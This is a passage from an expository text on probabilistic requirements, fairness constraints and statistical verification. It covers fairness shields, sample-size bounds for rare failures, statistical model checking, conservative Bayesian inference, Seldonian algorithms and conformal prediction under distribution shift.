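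Cano and colleagues give a simple shield for outcomes. It outputs heads whenever the average so far is at or below the target and tails otherwise. This keeps the average within 1/t of the target after t steps, no matter how the applicants change. But the shield's output doesn't depend on the original system's decisions, so a bank using it would grant or refuse loans based only on the running average.

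More refined shields assign a penalty to each change and keep the total low. To plan ahead, they need to know the probabilities of future inputs and decisions, a requirement that Henzinger and colleagues count as a limitation. They can also reach a point where only one decision is allowed. Suppose the bank must keep the gap in acceptance rates to at most 0.1 over each batch of 100 applicants, with 50 from each group. It has accepted 30 of the 50 from one group and 24 of the first 49 from the other. Refusing the last applicant would make the gap 0.12, so the shield must grant the loan, whatever the application contains. If the bank refused someone with the same application earlier in the batch, enforcing fairness between groups has made its decisions unfair between individuals.

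### Does the formula capture the demand?

People who object to unfair treatment rarely ask for equal conditional probabilities, and a bank can provide those and still behave badly. In the earlier example, it could accept 45 of the 60 qualified people in the first group and 45 people chosen at random from the second. This satisfies demographic parity exactly, but on average only 13 or 14 of the 45 people accepted from the second group are qualified. Many of the 45 will therefore default, which will seem to confirm that the group is a bad risk.

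Equalised odds would catch this bank, but it also misses some discrimination. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalised odds, points out that a definition based only on groups, outcomes and decisions cannot distinguish two systems in which these have the same joint distribution. For example, one employer might reject people because they lack a required licence, and another because of their surnames. Only the second is discriminating, but if the counts match, every such definition gives the same result for both.

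Legality also depends on more than a numerical threshold. The ratio of 0.8 comes from 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, under which a lower ratio was generally evidence of adverse impact. An employer could still justify the selection method, and a higher ratio didn't guarantee that the method was lawful. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) argues that European courts decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disparity is too large. A shield may even create a legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city had discriminated by discarding a promotion exam because of its racially unequal results.

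However, judgement without numbers has a poor record. A biased loan officer can give a plausible reason for each refusal, and only a comparison across hundreds of cases reveals the pattern. ProPublica could challenge COMPAS on false-positive rates, and Northpointe could respond on precision, because both measures are defined. The dispute led to a theorem that shows which demands cannot be met together. People who asked only for "fairness" could have argued for years without discovering that their demands were incompatible. A written formula also gives an applicant specific choices to contest, such as the label, population and tolerance.

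The critics seem right that a system can pass any of these formulas and still be unfair. A fair system can also fail one, since even a perfect predictor can fail demographic parity. But a formula can still be used to trigger an inquiry, as it was in the old hiring guidelines. An engineer can write this as a requirement that if the ratio of acceptance rates falls below 0.8 in any quarter, the bank must find the cause and publish its justification within 30 days. A monitor can check the ratio and the deadline, but people still have to judge whether the justification is good.

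## What finite evidence can establish

A bound on a probability applies to a whole distribution, but a test team has only a sample from it. One of the NASA patterns that Mavridou and colleagues collected requires verification "by measuring the average of the parameter over N repetitions". Suppose the parameter is the rock detector's success rate, the target is 80% and N is 100. A detector with a true rate of 75% still succeeds in at least 80 trials about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% falls short about 44% of the time. The team can't rule out such mistakes, but it can limit how often a bad detector passes. To set that limit, a checkable requirement has to include a confidence level as well as a target.

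### Two probabilities in one requirement

Engineers can write both readings of the pattern "estimate PARAMETER to within +−X with a Y% confidence" as formulas. Suppose a rover must estimate its distance from a rock to within 0.5 metres with 95% confidence. As a share of good estimates, the requirement is

P(|estimate − distance| ≤ 0.5) ≥ 0.95, where rocks follow 𝒟

In the statistical reading, the distance is a fixed unknown number d, and only the measurements are random:

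P(|estimate − d| ≤ 0.5 given that the distance is d) ≥ 0.95, for every d

Suppose the rover is always right about rocks within 20 metres and always wrong about rocks farther away. If 96% of rocks are within 20 metres, enough of its estimates are good. But it fails the statistical version, which must also hold for a rock at 25 metres.

Neither formula mentions a test. To add one to the version about shares, let p be the true share of good estimates, S a random sample of test cases, and L(S) a lower bound on p that the team calculates from the sample. The rover passes if L(S) ≥ 0.95, and the calculation must satisfy

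P(L(S) ≤ p) ≥ 1 − δ, whatever p is

The 0.95 is a probability over rocks, while 1 − δ is the confidence level, a probability over samples. If 1,930 of 2,000 estimates are good, the standard exact Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound of about 0.957 at 95% confidence, and the rover passes. If 193 of 200 are good, the observed share is the same but the lower bound is about 0.935, so the rover doesn't pass. The rover may still meet the requirement, but 200 estimates are too few to show it.

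### How many runs a claim needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple sample size. For k independent runs,

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to δ gives k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a precision of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact Clopper–Pearson method instead, because Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary. Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

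Extra precision costs far more than extra confidence.

| Precision | Confidence level | Runs by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1.84 million |

Under its risk budget, the delivery robot may miss at most one person in 100,000. Estimating its miss rate to within 10⁻⁵ would take 18 billion encounters by Hoeffding's inequality. Showing that the rate is below the limit takes far fewer encounters if the robot misses no one. If the miss rate were 10⁻⁵ or higher, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss would be at most (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 when n is about 300,000, so 300,000 encounters without a miss establish the limit at 95% confidence. A team that wants to allow one miss needs about 474,000 encounters and has to decide this before the test begins.

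The robot meets somebody once every ten hours, so 300,000 encounters would take one robot 342 years, or 1,000 robots about four months. A detector that just meets the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. Even one with a miss rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the limit, would pass only 74% of the time.

These numbers apply only if encounters are independent. If encounters came in groups of 100 that succeeded or failed together, perhaps because of the weather, 300,000 encounters would provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, which would support a limit of 10⁻³.

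### Statistical model checking

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to check a temporal formula on a model that is too large for an exhaustive search. A statistical model checker generates random runs, checks whether each one satisfies the path formula, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability that a run satisfies it. It returns "true" if the whole interval meets the required bound, "false" if the whole interval violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

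For the taxiing aircraft's requirement P≤0.001[F≤3 off], exact model checking computes a probability of 0.00102 and returns "false", while simulation would need about ten million runs for an even chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that excludes 0.001. However, simulation stores only one run at a time, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states in the chain.

Simulation is also poorly suited to estimating the probability that something eventually happens. If the chance of leaving the runway from *drifting* is one in a billion, the aircraft eventually leaves with probability 1, yet a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps each would probably contain no departure. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that a finite sample can never rule out an arbitrarily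 rare transition. The engineers must know which transitions are possible, or assume a lower limit on the probability of every possible one. If that limit is 0.001, they can rule out a transition at 95% confidence after visiting its starting state about 3,000 times without seeing it.

The confidence level is correct only if the tool uses a sound statistical method, and many tools don't. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that estimated error is zero, so the interval contains only 0, supposedly with 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues found that a similar interval for an average contained the true value about 39% of the time instead of 95%. The whole average came from an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000, which a sample of 500 runs usually didn't include.

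They also surveyed the default methods in existing tools. Of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs, five used a sound method. PRISM's simulator, which is separate from its exact model checker, was one of the other three. Of the ten tools that can determine automatically when to stop, only two used a sound method.

A tool that checks its interval after every run tends to stop at an unrepresentative moment. For example, a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when the observed rate is closer to 0 or 1, so a tool that stops once its interval is narrow enough is more likely to stop when the observed rate is too extreme. The simplest remedy is to calculate the number of runs in advance. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with the same guarantee as a uniformly sound fairness monitor. The tool can then stop at any time without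 weakening the guarantee. For Markov decision processes, their tool needed on average a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method needed. They also argue that most earlier methods for such models reused the same δ at every check, which invalidates those methods' proofs of correctness.

### Failures too rare to test for

The aviation limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would take three billion hours without a failure to establish at 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed will keep working. For an observer with no prior belief about a constant failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

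t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It must already have run for a billion hours to have an even chance of running for another billion.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in the failure rates of six programs to the target and estimated that finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of running in real time.

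Frequent faults tend to appear first, so each repair removes less risk than the one before. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and showing that it hasn't takes another long period without failure.

Software may be this reliable even though testing before use can't establish it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who say they set a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence level and the budget. They note that faster computers now allow far more simulated testing. At one second each, 300,000 simulated encounters take three and a half days. The main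 doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct.

### What prior belief can add

One response to the infeasibility argument is to count evidence besides test results, such as the conventional verification of a simple emergency-stop system. Assessors can express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and use Bayesian statistics to update it with test results. The result is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given everything the assessor believes, so it isn't a confidence level.

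With few or no failures, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only a partial belief, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this belief. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit to establish, which is higher than ε. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the rate is at most p is at least

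θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The least favourable prior concentrates the assessor's confidence at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the remaining belief just above p, because that is the unacceptable rate hardest to distinguish from success.

The table shows how many encounters are needed to reach a probability of 0.95 for the robot, with p = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁶. The last column also assumes that the miss rate can't be below 10⁻⁸.

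| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁶ | No misses | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 571,000 | 1,206,000 |
| 0.5 | 327,000 | 986,000 |
| 0.9 | 83,000 | 766,000 |

A strong prior reduces the test to just over a quarter of the classical 300,000 encounters. But a single miss makes the test with a strong prior nine times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the classical test. After a miss, the least favourable prior puts the 90% confidence at a miss rate of 10⁻⁸, because a miss is strong evidence against a rate that low.

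The Bayesian approach depends on whether anyone can justify a prior confidence of 0.9. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who knows only that a development method succeeded in all n earlier projects should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 0.9 therefore takes eight earlier projects, all successful. Each success would be a detector known to have a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁶, which is harder to establish than the claim about the robot. This makes the approach more convincing for a system with a simple verified safeguard than for a neural network on its own.

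Another response is to make a weaker claim. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure a 95% chance of running for another 52 hours without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that builds on this idea. A manufacturer deploys vehicles in stages, and safe operation in each stage supports a claim about the next period of use. This limits the risk taken at any time, but the public bears some of that risk before anyone has established the final limit.

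Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to be cautious can still end up dangerously optimistic if the log doesn't distinguish between types of failure. For example, a safety monitor might make 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards, while the log records only "four failures". A requirement for operational evidence should therefore specify that the log record the type of each failure.

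### Guarantees over training and calibration data

Some machine-learning methods build the second probability into training. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, take a constraint and a tolerated failure probability δ from the user. If D is the random training data, a(D) the model that the algorithm returns, and g the amount by which a model exceeds the permitted limit, the guarantee is

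P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) gives the example of a lending model in which the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates may be at most 0.15, with δ = 0.001. The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to train a candidate model that is predicted to meet the constraint, and the other, the safety data, to calculate an upper bound on the model's gap. It returns the model if the bound is at most 0.15, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

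Suppose the candidate has a gap of 0.08 on the safety data. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women in that data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.17, so the algorithm returns no model. With 5,000 of each, the bound is about 0.14 and the algorithm returns the candidate. In Hoag and colleagues' demonstration, which predicts house prices in two postcodes, the algorithm needed about 1,000 data points before it returned models. Those models were less accurate than ordinary linear regression, but they never violated the constraint on new data, whereas linear regression always did.

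The probability in the guarantee ranges over the data sets the algorithm might have received, and "No Solution Found" counts as a success. A user may wrongly infer that at least 99.9% of the returned models are fair. Suppose 1,000 banks run the algorithm on a problem for which every candidate is unfair. On average, at most one bank receives a model, which is consistent with the guarantee, but any model returned is unfair.

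Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, makes a different kind of promise. The classifier outputs a set of labels, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the set must contain the correct label with a chosen probability, say 0.9. The method works with any trained classifier:

1. Collect 99 labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. Give each image an error score, such as one minus the score that the classifier gave the correct label.
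3. Take the 90th smallest error score as the threshold.
4. For a new image, output every label whose error score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the error score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The probability that this score is within the threshold is therefore at least 90/100. The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, although a bad one produces large sets.

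The 0.9 is an average over both the calibration images and the new image. Once the engineers have calibrated the classifier, its coverage is fixed and may be below 0.9. With 99 calibration images, almost half of calibration sets give coverage below 0.9, and about one in ten gives coverage below 0.86. To be 95% confident that the classifier they deploy has at least 90% coverage, engineers should use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

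Coverage is also an average over conditions. If four in five images are taken at midday and the rest under a low sun, sets that contain the correct label for every midday image but only half of the low-sun images have a coverage of 0.9. A classifier can also reach 0.9 by outputting every label for 90% of images, chosen at random, and an empty set for the rest. A requirement on coverage should therefore also limit set size.

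| Statement | What the probability ranges over | What a user may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| "miss rate below 10⁻⁵, at 95% confidence" | repeated tests of the same detector | this detector has a 95% chance of meeting the limit |
| Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.001 | possible training data sets | 99.9% of returned models meet the constraint |
| conformal coverage of 90% | calibration sets and new cases together | this classifier's sets are right 90% of the time in all conditions |
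| Bayesian probability of 0.95 | the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate | 95% of such verdicts will prove correct |

### When the conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the inputs the system meets in operation follow the distribution that produced the evidence. If the mix of light in the conformal example changes to half midday and half low sun, coverage falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for such a shift by weighting the calibration images. Midday images get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and low-sun images get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. This restores the 90% guarantee if the engineers know the new mix and the relation between images and labels hasn't changed. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, here from 1,000 calibration images to about 640. Weighting can't correct for fog if none of the calibration images shows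 it.

A method that Aolaritei and colleagues proposed in 2025 requires only a limit on how far the mix of cases can shift, not the new mix itself. If at most 5% of cases can change arbitrarily, engineers can keep 90% coverage by calibrating for 95%. But the change in light affects 30% of cases, so they would have to calibrate for 120%, and the only safe output would be a set containing every label. Such methods suit small shifts, and somebody has to justify the limit.

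Engineers can also monitor the assumption while the system is running. If they assumed that 20% of images are taken in low sun and the real share is 50%, a few dozen independent images are usually enough to reveal the difference. The monitor needs a light sensor but no correct labels, and a confidence sequence lets it check after every image without raising more false alarms. The monitor can't detect changes in conditions it doesn't measure.

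Retraining breaks the link in another way, because the evidence is about a network no longer in use. Zhao and colleagues handle updates, or a move to another country, by including the assessor's belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. For example, if the assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good, the new version meets the limit with probability at least 0.85. This argument can't raise that lower bound above 0.9, however long the old version ran. Further confidence has to come from testing the new version, or from better evidence that the update did no harm.

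Repeated testing makes a bad detector more likely to pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad detector, and a team retrains and retests with fresh data until one passes, ten bad versions have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. The team can keep the total chance within 5% by dividing it among a planned number of attempts. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and each test of the robot requires about 530,000 encounters without a miss instead of 300,000. This only works if each attempt uses new data. If the developers study the failures and retrain the network on them, a second test on the same images partly measures what the network has memorised. The same problem arises when a Seldonian user adjusts the settings after "No Solution Found" and reuses the safety data. Confidence sequences let a team check the results of one version as often as it likes, but they don't let it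 pool results from several versions as if they were one.

The last difficulty is that the surroundings can react to the system. Henzinger and colleagues describe a college that announces a cut-off grade and applicants who then pay for private lessons to reach it. The applicants on whom the college based its cut-off are then no longer typical of those who apply. Likewise, pedestrians who learn that a robot always stops may start walking in front of it. Henzinger and colleagues have built separate monitors for populations that change in this way, on the assumption that engineers can model the system as a series of decisions.

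A system's own actions can also hide the evidence of whether they were needed. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using data recorded before the car braked and a model of how other drivers would have responded. The count of false alarms then depends on that model, and they acknowledge that the reconstruction may not be definitive.

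Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. After each prediction, the software makes its next sets slightly larger if the last set missed the correct label and slightly smaller if it didn't. With a typical step size of 0.01, the method guarantees that the share of misses over 10,000 predictions is within one percentage point of the 10% target, even if an opponent chooses the images. The software has to find out the correct label after each prediction, which a robot on the street often can't do. The guarantee also covers only the long-run share of misses, so an opponent could still make the misses happen when a person is in the way.
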